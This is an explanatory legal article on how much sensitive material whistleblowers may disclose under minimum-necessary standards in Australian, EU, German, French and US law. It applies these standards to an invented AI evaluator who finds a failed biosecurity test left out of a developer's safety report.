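# How Much Sensitive Technical Material a Whistleblower May Disclose: Minimum-Necessary Standards and AI Safety Reports

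## What is a minimum-necessary disclosure standard?

A minimum-necessary disclosure standard is a legal rule that protects a whistleblower only for disclosing the information needed to reveal a wrong. A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and tells a person who might act on it. The rule covers her if she passes on the one memo that shows her employer lied to a regulator, but if she also sends ten thousand unrelated files, she may be held responsible for disclosing those. American health-privacy rules under HIPAA use the phrase "minimum necessary" for patient records, while whistleblower laws that contain the idea tend to word it differently.

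Australian company law has about the plainest wording. Section 1317AAD of the Commonwealth of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001) protects certain disclosures to members of parliament and journalists, on condition that the extent of the information "is no greater than is necessary to inform the recipient" of the misconduct. Informing someone takes less than proving the claim. One sentence can inform a journalist that a bank cheated its customers, but the newspaper's lawyers will want the documents. Several other conditions in the section depend on what the person had reasonable grounds to believe, but this one doesn't mention belief, so an honest misjudgment about quantity might be no excuse. The section also doesn't separate the acceptable part of a disclosure from the excess. Because the limit is a condition of protection, on the wording a person who includes too much could lose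 protection for the whole disclosure.

Sensitive technical material makes the question harder because the same file can prove wrongdoing and cause harm in the wrong hands. A record of an AI model explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen is good evidence that the model is dangerous, but it also contains the instructions. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues for stronger protection but warns against a law that would protect every disclosure about advanced models. Under such a law, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone to run it) by hiring an employee who had access to them. Publicly disclosing a dangerous capability could also help a hostile group or state reproduce it.

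A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what an AI developer knows about building its models fits this definition. Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. The companies have an obvious interest in making this argument, but the worry is real, at least for model weights.

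### Four legal questions

When an employee copies a file and gives it to a regulator, several separate questions arise: whether she got the file lawfully, whether she could lawfully pass it on, whether her employer may dismiss her, and whether anyone may sue or prosecute her. Answering one does not settle the others, though people often combine them into the single question of whether she was "allowed" to do it.

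Richard Boyle's case in Australia shows that the law can treat acquiring information (getting or copying it) very differently from disclosing it (passing it to someone else). Boyle, a debt collector at the Australian Taxation Office, thought the office was applying an aggressive policy to taxpayers indiscriminately. In October 2017 he lodged an internal disclosure that met the requirements of the public-sector whistleblower statute. The official handling the disclosure wrongly decided that it did not concern serious misconduct and dropped the investigation. Prosecutors later charged Boyle over his preparations for the disclosure, which included photographing taxpayer information and secretly recording colleagues.

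The statute gave Boyle immunity for "making" a disclosure, and the appeal was about what that word covered. The Human Rights Law Centre's *South Australian Court of Appeal rules whistleblowers have no immunity* sets out the three readings before the court in 2024. Boyle argued that "making" covered earlier acts that reasonably formed part of the process. The Centre, which took part as a friend of the court, proposed covering earlier acts only if they were closely connected to the disclosure and reasonably necessary for a valid one. That would have been a necessity test for acquiring information. Prosecutors said the immunity did not cover evidence-gathering at all, and the court agreed. One judge observed that the statute requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing, and leaves investigation to the agency. AAP's *Investigating not covered by whistleblower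 law* reported that another, Justice Lovell, did not accept that whistleblowers need to be free to run their own investigations for the scheme to work.

The High Court of Australia's *Boyle v Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions & Anor* (2024) rejected a further appeal because it lacked sufficient prospects of success. Boyle was therefore immune from prosecution for disclosing the information, but not for collecting it. According to InDaily Queensland's *Calls for reforms after ATO whistleblower's years-long ordeal* (2025), he eventually admitted four charges, down from 66. Seven years after Boyle went public, the judge recorded no conviction and imposed a $500, 12-month good-behaviour bond. The court's reasoning fits these facts a little awkwardly, because it relies on the agency to investigate and this agency had failed to do so.

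An employer can also dismiss someone over a disclosure without going to court. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

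*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives more detail. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and are firmly on the researchers' side. According to the commentary, Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error at OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. If those accounts are right, Wang's dispute is about acquiring information and Balesni's is about disclosure, yet both received the same sanction. The three researchers also say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. If so, they were doing assigned work, and it is not obvious that a whistleblower statute would help them at all.

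In the United States, much depends on which statute applies. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, no general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation. Some federal laws cover particular industries, such as railways and food. States also have their own laws, and California's matters most for AI.

That leaves lawsuits and prosecution. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter sets a prison term of up to ten years for stealing trade secrets. The offender must intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the owner will be injured. Someone who sends a test result to a safety regulator does not appear to meet these requirements, but she may still have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but few employees would want to risk a lawsuit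 to find out whether theirs is enforceable.

A law can also settle one of the four questions without settling the next. The federal immunity for confidential reports, in the same chapter, removes liability under trade secret law but does not ban dismissal. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain safety staff or binding them to silence by contract, but it does not grant immunity from prosecution.

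### Who receives the material

The answers depend on who receives the disclosure. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts recipients into three levels: the employer, a government body, and everyone else, including the press. Lawyers and legislators need separate categories because the statutes often treat them differently.

A report inside the company raises the fewest difficulties, since the material never leaves. California law protects a covered employee who reports to a manager, or to a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside the company, it protects reports to the state Attorney General and federal authorities. It does not list lawyers, but the federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures to them as well as to government officials. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), on people who report breaches of Union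 law, lets a person report to a regulator without going to the employer first. It also forbids the regulator to use or disclose trade secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires. The law tends to allow more disclosure to regulators largely because they can be under a duty to keep the material secret.

Laws differ on whether whistleblowers may disclose to legislators. SB 53 does not list state legislators as recipients. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed federal law, would protect reports to Congress as well as to regulators and supervisors, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports the bill. Australia's *Corporations Act* allows public-interest disclosures to members of parliament and journalists on the same terms. The whistleblower must first make a protected report, wait at least 90 days, have no reason to think that anyone is acting on the report, and give written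 notice. If there is a substantial and imminent danger to health or safety, the 90-day wait does not apply, but the earlier report and the notice are still required.

Protection for going to the press is the hardest to get. SB 53 does not list journalists, and the federal immunity covers only disclosures in confidence and court filings under seal. The EU Directive protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when a regulator has not taken appropriate action in the time allowed (normally three months, up to six in justified cases) or when the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public. An outside safety organisation of the kind in the OpenAI dispute is generally treated like a newspaper, even if its staff understand the material better than any official would.

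### Three kinds of rule

Under a necessity test, a court compares what the person disclosed with what was needed to reveal the wrongdoing. The Australian clause is a strict example. Article 21 of the EU Directive is more forgiving because it depends on what the person had reasonable grounds to believe was necessary. The test is attractive because a whistleblower can apply it to each document before sending anything. But she has to do this before any investigation has begun, when she may not know which document will matter.

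A balancing test has no fixed limit on quantity. The court weighs factors such as the relevance of the material, how much was disclosed, who received it and what harm followed, so surplus material counts against the whistleblower but does not necessarily deprive her of protection. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Fact Sheet* recommends a simple version for public-sector whistleblowers. It would bar retaliation if the public interest in the information outweighs the public interest in secrecy, provided the person first made a reasonable effort to use an official complaints channel, where an effective one exists. Balancing is fairer to people who made understandable mistakes, but whistleblowers cannot easily predict the outcome before they disclose. The Institute for Law & AI similarly complains that even lawyers often struggle to predict how the protections American judges have developed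 case by case will apply.

Purpose-limited immunities work differently. Outside court filings, the federal trade secret immunity in the U.S. Code covers only disclosures made in confidence to an official or an attorney, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It has no express limit on volume. As worded, it could cover a thick folder sent in confidence to an official but not even a single page sent to a reporter. It does not excuse obtaining material unlawfully, and it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

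### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. An evaluator at a large AI developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Hers measure whether a model would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A new model fails one of these tests by giving more help than the developer's own rules allow, and the developer releases it anyway. The published safety report describes several biological tests but leaves out the failed one.

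She believes the omission was deliberate, but she could be wrong. A colleague may have found a fault in the test and rerun it. If she is right, and the developer is large enough for the relevant parts of SB 53 to apply, she may have a violation to report. The California law requires such developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they generally have to describe and justify any redaction, and this report shows no sign of one.

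Her work account gives her access to everything below except the first item, which she knows from memory. The developer gave her that access to test models and has never agreed to let her copy anything for another purpose.

1. Her own recollection is what she saw and heard, including roughly when the test ran, who was there and what people said about the result.
2. The dated results table is a short record of the model's score on each test, with the day of each run and the limit that the developer had set.
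3. The emails about the release decision are messages in which managers and staff discussed the failed test and whether to go ahead, and some of them may include advice from the company's lawyers.
4. The full test transcripts are word-for-word records of what the testers typed and what the model answered, including any answers that would be useful to someone making a weapon.
5. The evaluation code is the software that puts the questions to the model and scores its answers, and another expert with access to the model could use it to repeat the test.
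6. The user chat logs are records of conversations between the released model and members of the public, many of whom will have typed in private things about themselves.
7. The model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so a person with a copy and enough computing power could run the model outside the developer's control.

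## What does the EU Whistleblower Directive mean by "necessary"?

Article 5 of the EU Whistleblower Directive defines fourteen terms, but not "necessary". The word matters most in Article 21, which lifts liability for disclosures. Its meaning has to come from the surrounding articles and from the recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Here the articles are more favorable to whistleblowers than some of the recitals.

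A directive requires member states to pass laws that achieve a given result. An employee facing a lawsuit will therefore normally rely on a national statute, and some of these statutes differ from the EU text.

### Who qualifies for protection

A whistleblower must first qualify for protection under Article 6. She needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She must also report inside the organisation, report to a competent authority (usually a regulator) or make a public disclosure that meets Article 15. Necessity is not one of these conditions, which matters when someone sends too much.

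Under recital 32 of the Directive, a whistleblower who reports something untrue by honest mistake keeps her protection, and her motives are irrelevant. Recital 43 extends protection to people who raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence, but not to people who pass on unsubstantiated rumours. The Directive is stricter about subject matter. A breach has to be unlawful, or at least defeat the purpose of a rule, in an area the Directive covers, such as product safety, public health or consumer protection. An alarming test result that reveals no such breach is not covered unless national law goes further.

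Article 15 adds conditions for going public, such as inaction by the authorities or an imminent danger to the public. Under recital 79, whether the authorities responded appropriately is an objective question, so disagreeing with the regulator may not be enough. Closing a case because the breach was clearly minor can count as an appropriate response. A whistleblower can also bypass the authorities if she reasonably believes that reporting to them would risk retaliation or have little chance of success. Recital 81's examples are evidence that someone could destroy and an authority that is colluding with the wrongdoer.

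### What she believed, and about which information

Article 21(2) of the Directive contains the main necessity test. A person who reports or publicly discloses information incurs no liability "of any kind" if she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing it was "necessary for revealing a breach". This protection overrides nondisclosure agreements and loyalty clauses, and under Article 24 an employer cannot remove it by contract. It covers civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability (Recital 91).

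A court applying this test has to ask what the whistleblower had reason to think when she sent the material. Suppose an engineer gives a regulator three inspection reports because each seems to show a different defect, and investigators later find that the first report alone proved everything. She is still covered, even though the other two reports turned out to be unnecessary. Article 21(2) does not repeat the phrase "at the time of reporting" from Article 6, but it is hard to see what other moment it could mean. The whistleblower's grounds also have to be reasonable, so someone who sends a regulator an entire shared drive on the theory that more is always better would probably fail, even if she was sincere.

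Some recitals are worded more strictly. Recital 97 offers a defence to lawsuits "provided that the information reported or publicly disclosed was necessary to reveal the breach", and recital 98 has similar wording for trade secrets. Neither passage mentions belief. An employer's lawyers would certainly quote them, but the employer should lose the argument, because the reasonable-belief wording appears twice in Article 21 and again in recital 91.

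The test also applies to each piece of information separately. Under Recital 91, protection does not extend to "superfluous information that the person revealed without having such reasonable grounds". If a whistleblower sends fifty relevant pages along with a customer list that she had no reason to include, she may be liable for disclosing the list but remains protected for the fifty pages. Under the Australian clause, by contrast, she might have lost all her protection by including the list.

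The Directive does not settle how much of a document a whistleblower may disclose when only part of it is relevant. A forty-page board paper might discuss a faulty product on only two pages. The wording favours sending just those two, since the test concerns information rather than files. But a regulator might doubt that two loose pages are authentic, and the whistleblower could reasonably think that only the complete paper would prove it.

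### How much it takes to reveal a breach

A larger uncertainty is what "revealing" requires. On a narrow reading, a person reveals a breach by telling someone about it. An employer could then argue that two sentences would have revealed the breach and no document was necessary, since the Directive protects even people who report bare suspicions. On a broader reading, revealing a breach means showing it well enough for an authority to establish what happened.

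The broader reading fits the rest of the text better. Recital 92 gives immunity to people who copy documents or carry them off the premises, which would have little point if a bare allegation were always enough. The authority's follow-up includes checking whether the allegations are accurate, and under recital 86 member states should ensure that it can use the information as evidence where appropriate. According to recital 62, wrongdoers may also conceal or destroy evidence, so a regulator who asks for the documents later may get nothing.

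The broader reading has no obvious limit, because one more document nearly always makes a report slightly more convincing. A workable version would count an item as necessary if a reasonable person in the whistleblower's position would have expected the breach to be materially harder to establish without it. However, a court could choose a stricter interpretation.

An employer might also argue that the whistleblower did not need to disclose anything to the regulator, because telling the compliance department would have revealed the breach just as well. This argument should fail because Article 10 lets a whistleblower go straight to a regulator, and a necessity test that required her to go to the company first would take that choice away.

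Article 15 determines whether a whistleblower may go public, and Article 21 governs what she may include. The necessity test has the same wording for public disclosures as for reports to a regulator, but the answer may differ. For example, a machine's serial number helps an inspector find the machine but is of almost no use to newspaper readers.

### Dismissal for sending too much

Disclosing more material than necessary does not by itself remove a whistleblower's protection against dismissal, because necessity is not one of the conditions in Article 6. Under Article 21(5), if she shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment, the detriment is presumed to be retaliation. The employer must then prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

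The employer may reply that it dismissed her for leaking the customer list and had no objection to the rest of the report. Recital 93 makes this defence difficult, because the employer has to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the reporting. Dismissing her for a leak contained in the report would seem to be linked to the reporting. But Article 21(4) leaves liability for unnecessary acts to ordinary law, which would give the employer a real argument.

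National law can make the argument easier. *Raising the Floor* (2026), a study of all 27 national laws by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, gave 14 countries zero for their rules on the burden of proof. In several countries, employers can win by citing broadly framed "justified reasons", which the group thinks encourages them to investigate a whistleblower after she reports. Surplus material would be easy to find in such an investigation.

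### Getting and copying the material

Article 21(3) deals with acquisition separately. A whistleblower incurs no liability for acquiring or accessing the information she reported unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". Under Recital 92, for example, she may copy documents to which she has lawful access, or remove them from the premises, even "in breach of contractual or other clauses" that make them the company's property. She is also immune from civil and employment liability for reading a co-worker's emails, opening files that she does not normally use or photographing the premises. If she commits a crime such as trespassing or hacking, national criminal law applies.

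Richard Boyle, the Australian tax official, had immunity for disclosing information but not for collecting it. The Directive provides some immunity for both, but because Boyle faced criminal charges, a European court would still have had to decide whether his offences were self-standing.

The meaning of "self-standing" is disputed. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024), a copy of its report on how member states had put the Directive into national law, treats an offence as self-standing if it is unrelated to the disclosure or not necessary for revealing a breach. This would make necessity decisive for acquiring information as well as disclosing it, and might excuse a minor offence that produced essential proof. The Commission's view does not bind the courts, and it is hard to reconcile with recital 92, which leaves trespassing and hacking to national law without any exception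 for essential proof.

Roughly half of the member states transposed this rule incorrectly, usually by leaving out the "self-standing" requirement. The European Commission thinks this makes the immunity ineffective. In a country where taking trade secrets is a crime, for instance, the exception for criminal offences could remove most of the immunity.

Article 21(3) is also limited to information "which is reported or publicly disclosed". On that wording, someone who copies ten thousand files and sends fifty has immunity only for acquiring the fifty. Ordinary law governs her acquisition of the rest, and recital 92 directs national courts to consider whether her conduct was necessary and proportionate. Careful selection before sending therefore does not fully protect someone who copied indiscriminately.

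### Lawsuits and trade secrets

If the company sues, Article 21(7) of the Directive lets the whistleblower rely on her disclosure to ask the court to dismiss the case. This defence covers claims for defamation, disclosure of trade secrets, and breach of copyright, secrecy or data protection rules, among others. She again needs reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary. Under recital 97, the company has to prove that she does not meet the conditions, which helps a whistleblower who may no longer have access to the files. According to the European Commission, most member states narrowed this defence, for example by excluding public disclosures or people who helped the whistleblower.

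Article 3(2) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive 2016/943) treats a disclosure as lawful if EU or national law allows it. The Whistleblower Directive relies on this provision, so a whistleblower who meets its conditions may lawfully disclose trade secrets in a report. The strict wording of recital 98 matters most here, because a company could use it to argue that those conditions include actual necessity. The better answer is that Article 21's only necessity condition for disclosing information is a reasonable belief that the disclosure is necessary.

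Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive separately requires courts to reject a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest. This exception does not expressly require the disclosure to be necessary, but it depends on the person's purpose, which is irrelevant to protection under the Whistleblower Directive. Recital 98 of the Whistleblower Directive keeps this exception available for disclosures outside that directive's scope. The exception may be the main EU protection left for an AI company employee whose concern falls outside the listed areas, but it does not protect against dismissal or a claim for breach of contract.

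### Material that necessity does not unlock

Some material remains protected even when disclosing it is necessary to reveal a breach. Under Article 3(3) of the Directive, the rules on classified information, legal and medical privilege, the secrecy of judicial deliberations and criminal procedure continue to apply. For example, the Directive does not override the privilege protecting an email in which a company's lawyer warns that a product launch would be illegal, even if that email is the best evidence of the breach. Under recital 27, however, members of other professions, such as accountants, can report information protected by professional rules if this is necessary to reveal a breach.

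Many national laws extend these exclusions too far. The European Commission found problems with how about half of the member states treat national security and classified information. Some of these states exclude all such information, even in policy areas that the Directive covers. Most member states also transposed the exclusions for privilege and judicial secrecy incorrectly. Some exempt anything subject to a general duty of professional secrecy, which could cover much of what employees know.

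### Germany and France

Germany's whistleblower statute, the Bundestag's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), stays close to the Directive on this point. Section 35 has one rule for acquiring information, with the exception for self-standing offences, and another for passing it on, which protects a person who had sufficient reason to believe that doing so was necessary to uncover a breach. The European Court of Human Rights weighs several factors in whistleblower cases (*Halet v. Luxembourg* is a recent example). The bill's explanatory notes describe the resulting criteria as so blurred that people who reported externally faced a considerable risk, which is why the drafters wanted written rules.

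France applies different tests for civil and criminal liability. For protection from civil damages, its 2016 whistleblower law, as amended in 2022, requires the person to have had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing all of the information was necessary to safeguard the interests at stake. For protection from criminal liability, Article 122-9 of the Penal Code requires the disclosure to be necessary and proportionate, and it does not mention belief. A French whistleblower who makes a reasonable mistake about how much to disclose may therefore defeat a damages claim but still risk criminal liability. The same article also excuses taking documents if the person learned of their contents lawfully. The Government Accountability Project lists France among the countries that go beyond the Directive's minimum in shielding whistleblowers from liability.

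The group criticises both countries for requiring more than reasonable belief for protection, and France for also keeping a good-faith test. Germany's overall score of 10 out of 20 was the lowest in the EU, but the group attributes this mainly to weak rules on remedies and the burden of proof.

### Courts and the 2026 evaluations

Court rulings on the meaning of "necessary" are hard to find. The closest one in *Raising the Floor* is a Czech decision from October 2025 between Podrazilová and the State Institute for Drug Control. The study cites it for the rule that protection begins only when a person makes a report, and found the same restriction in the laws of Austria, Bulgaria, Latvia and Poland, and in Belgium's public-sector law. A careful whistleblower has to look through documents to decide which ones are necessary, but under this rule she has no clear protection while doing so.

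The EU's court has had few occasions to clarify what "necessary" means. The Commission sued several member states there for passing their whistleblower laws late, which led to significant fines. But as of April 2026, the Commission had taken no enforcement action over faults in the laws' content, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

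Article 27 of the Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the rules were working. According to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije), the evaluation was still under way when national experts met in Brussels on 27 November 2026. Their agenda included the preliminary findings of a supporting study.

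Outside groups have published more, but little of it concerns how much a whistleblower may disclose. *Raising the Floor* does not include necessity among its twenty standards, but it finds that 22 of the 27 countries substantially comply with the ban on gag orders, so most national laws contain the basic rule that a contract cannot silence a whistleblower. The study mostly assesses legal texts, so it cannot show how often courts penalise people for disclosing more than necessary. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, reports in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many stakeholders said overly restrictive confidentiality rules could undermine public scrutiny.

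### The evaluator's seven items

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example works in the EU, leaving the failed test out of the safety report is a breach within the Directive's scope, and she goes to a regulator. Her recollection and the dated results table are clearly covered, since they show that the test took place and that the model exceeded the developer's limit. Emails in which managers discuss leaving out the result are covered too, even if she had to search for them, but the Directive does not override the privilege in any advice from the company's lawyers. The full transcripts are doubtful. Some of them would help if the developer claimed the test was faulty, but she would struggle to explain why the regulator needed the answers that could help someone make a weapon. The evaluation code is also doubtful. It is relevant to whether the test worked, but she could simply tell the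 regulator that it exists. The user chat logs look superfluous because they date from after the release and show nothing about the missing result, and they raise separate questions under the Directive's article on personal data. The model weights also look superfluous. To be immune for sending them, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the regulator could not uncover the omission without them, which is hard to argue when she already has the results table.

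## When do United States courts protect an employee who copies company documents?

Unlike the EU Directive, American retaliation laws usually have no written rule about copying an employer's files. They bar an employer from punishing "protected activity", such as complaining about discrimination or taking part in a lawsuit over it, and judges must decide whether copying documents counts.

These disputes often begin when an employee sues her employer and the company finds copies of its confidential files among the documents she hands over in discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its relevant documents. The company dismisses her for breaking its confidentiality policy or countersues for breach of contract, and she replies that she took the files to prove her case. *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (Gilman, 2008), a federal appeals court opinion, explains why judges are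 reluctant to protect either all copying or none. With no protection, a company could use its privacy policy as a lawful excuse to fire people who gather evidence against it, but blanket protection would let employees stockpile confidential papers in case they ever fell out with their employer.

### Niswander and the six factors

Kathleen Niswander, who handled claims from home for the Cincinnati Insurance Company, joined a class action accusing the company of discriminating against women. In 2005, one of the lawyers asked her for any documents that might help. She later admitted that she had nothing to support a claim of unequal pay. She sent papers about a different grievance, her belief that her supervisor was retaliating against her for joining the lawsuit. Some were emails about her performance, and others came from claim files and contained policyholders' personal information. The claim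 files didn't show retaliation, but she sent them because they reminded her of incidents she considered retaliatory. The company fired her when it found out.

The appeals court ruled for the company. Judge Gilman asked whether it was reasonable for her to give the documents to her lawyers, and listed six factors:

1. how she obtained the documents;
2. to whom she gave them;
3. what they contained, which covers both the need to keep them confidential and their relevance to her claim;
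4. why she gave them, including whether she was answering a discovery request;
5. the scope of the employer's privacy policy;
6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Only the first two factors helped Niswander, and only slightly. She held the files lawfully, but she had searched them for evidence, and the court did not consider that innocent acquisition. Giving them to her lawyers was better than giving them to a colleague, but she could have written notes of the incidents for the lawyers instead. The judges added that they would have analysed the case differently if the documents had reasonably supported her pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed that they did. That comes close to the EU's reasonable-belief test, but Niswander had already conceded the point.

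The remark about searching creates a problem for whistleblowers, who often have to look through files to find out whether anything is wrong. Gilman based it on a contrast between two earlier cases. In Kempcke v. Monsanto (1998), a manager found papers on his company-issued computer that seemed to reveal a plan to weed out older managers. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and the court allowed his retaliation claim to proceed. In O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas (1996), a man who had just missed a promotion went through his supervisor's desk that night, copied a file marked as sensitive and showed it to a co-worker, and he lost his case. Niswander's case falls between the two, and the court considered it closer to O'Day.

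### Quinlan and the seven factors

Joyce Quinlan was the executive director of human resources at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright when the company promoted a man above her. She thought he was less qualified and suspected sex discrimination across the company. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New Jersey Supreme Court answers a document dilemma* (2010), she copied 1,800 pages that showed a pattern of discrimination in pay and promotions. The employment law firm Littler (2010) pointed out that the pages included colleagues' Social Security numbers and salaries, and that Quinlan had signed a confidentiality agreement. She gave the pages to her lawyers and sued, and the lawyers handed them over in discovery. She later copied her new supervisor's performance appraisal, and her lawyers used it when they questioned him under oath. The company then fired her.

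New Jersey's highest court took the *Niswander* factors as its starting point and expanded them. Its opinion, *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (Hoens, 2010), tells courts to weigh seven things:

1. How the employee got the document. Coming across it in the ordinary course of her job favours her.
2. What she did with it. Showing it to a lawyer to assess or pursue a claim favours her, while passing it to colleagues who had no right to see it favours the employer.
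3. What it contains. The employer's interest is strong if the document is legally privileged, reveals a trade secret or includes other people's personal details.
4. Whether she broke a clear confidentiality policy, and whether the employer routinely enforced it.
5. How relevant the document was, compared with the disruption that its use or disclosure caused. A document at the centre of the claim helps her, and one that she used mainly to embarrass someone does not.
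6. Why she copied it when she could have described it to her lawyer, who could then have requested it. It helps her if the employer would probably have discarded or destroyed it, or if someone would have questioned its authenticity.
7. How the ruling would affect the purposes of the anti-discrimination law and the balance between the rights of employers and employees.

The court reinstated a judgment of about $10.6 million for Quinlan, but it agreed with the trial judge that taking the documents, including the appraisal, was unprotected and that the company was free to fire her for it. Her lawyers' use of the appraisal in the lawsuit was protected. The jury had to decide whether the company fired her for taking the documents or for that use of the appraisal, and it believed Quinlan. The company would probably have had a much stronger defence if it had fired her as soon as it saw the 1,800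 pages.

Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010) called the test "murky" and warned that it might shield employees from discipline for taking confidential papers. The firm had filed a brief for an employers' association in the case. The first criticism is fair, but the second is overstated, because the court said explicitly that employers could still discipline employees for taking documents and that employees who took them ran a high risk.

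### When the employer sues

An employee can lose her retaliation claim and still owe the company nothing. Cincinnati Insurance countersued Niswander for conversion, the civil wrong of taking someone else's property. The trial court rejected the claim, and the company did not appeal.

Mary Cafasso, chief scientist at the military technology company General Dynamics C4 Systems, fared worse. She believed the company was hiding new inventions from the Army, which had a contractual right to use them. After learning that her job would end, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, or tens of thousands of pages. She then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a fraud case on the government's behalf. The company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement.

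In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (Gould, 2011), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld judgment for the company. Cafasso argued that public policy should stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone exposing fraud. The judges saw "some merit" in this argument but did not decide whether to recognize an exception, because none they could imagine would have covered her. She had chosen files by browsing folder and file names, without opening any documents. She testified that if something looked worth investigating, she "just grabbed the whole folder". The files included privileged messages, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application that the government had ordered kept secret. She said she had been giving information to government investigators, but the court found that this did not excuse taking so much.

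Judge Gould wrote that if a court ever adopts the exception, the employee will have to show that removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue her claim. This is a necessity test for acquiring information, much like the one the Human Rights Law Centre proposed in Boyle's case in Australia. Gould's test was only a suggestion, because the court did not have to decide the point. The court also left Cafasso liable for part of the company's legal fees, while acknowledging that fee awards can discourage others from exposing fraud.

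The eleven gigabytes she copied did not help her fraud case either. The court dismissed it because her complaint did not identify any false claim for payment, even though she had access to the company's records. During the lawsuit she had also refused to say which of the thousands of documents supported her allegations. Her retaliation claim failed because the executive who closed her department testified that he had not known about her complaints.

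Matthew Erhart, an auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, did better against a similar countersuit. He copied bank files, reported his concerns to federal regulators and sent some material to his mother for safekeeping. In 2017 a federal judge refused to throw out his public-policy defence before trial. Erhart said that he had kept to documents connected with the wrongdoing he suspected and that he feared the bank would destroy evidence, explanations that Cafasso could not give.

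The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in some federal retaliation cases, was also reluctant to reject a whistleblower's claim without hearing the evidence. In Vannoy v. Celanese, the employee had made a whistleblower submission to the tax authorities and had sent company files to his personal email account, including one with about 1,600 people's Social Security numbers. An administrative judge ruled for the company without a hearing. In 2011 the Board sent the case back for a hearing on whether the information was the kind that federal whistleblower programmes were meant to attract, and whether he had obtained it lawfully.

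### When a prosecutor gets involved

Ivonne Saavedra was a clerk for the school board in North Bergen, New Jersey, assigned to a team that assessed children with learning disabilities. She sued the board for discrimination and retaliation. Her lawyer then gave the board, at its request, several hundred documents that she had taken. According to the prosecution, she had taken 367 confidential student records, including a schedule naming pupils who were seeing the school psychiatrist, and 69 of the records were the board's only file copies. The board told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct.

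Saavedra argued that *Quinlan* had made such copying legal. The court that decided *Quinlan* disagreed in *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (Patterson, 2015). Justice Anne Patterson wrote that the seven factors govern retaliation claims and do not give anyone immunity from prosecution. Saavedra could have requested the files in discovery, where a judge could have checked their relevance and ordered the children's names removed. If she feared that the board would destroy evidence, she could have asked a court to preserve it even before she sued.

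The ruling left Saavedra one defence. New Jersey law excuses a person from theft if she honestly believed that she had a right to take the property, and Patterson said that a jury considering this defence could look at much the same facts as in a *Quinlan* case. No jury considered it, and Conte (2016) reported that the charges would be dropped once Saavedra completed six months of supervised release.

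It remained unclear whether the records were relevant to her lawsuit, which the majority observed was mainly about pay and working conditions. Her complaint also alleged breaches of unspecified "child study regulations". Some of the files may conceivably have been relevant to that allegation, but the court could not tell at this early stage because it did not have a full record.

### What the rulings have in common

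| Case | What the employee took | Who received it | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Day (1996) | Sensitive personnel file from a supervisor's desk | A co-worker | Employee lost | Serious breach of trust |
| Kempcke (1998) | Papers found on his work computer | His lawyer | Retaliation claim went ahead | Innocent acquisition, no misuse |
| Niswander (2008) | Emails and insurance claim files | Her lawyers | Employee lost | Irrelevant to the pay claim; notes would have served |
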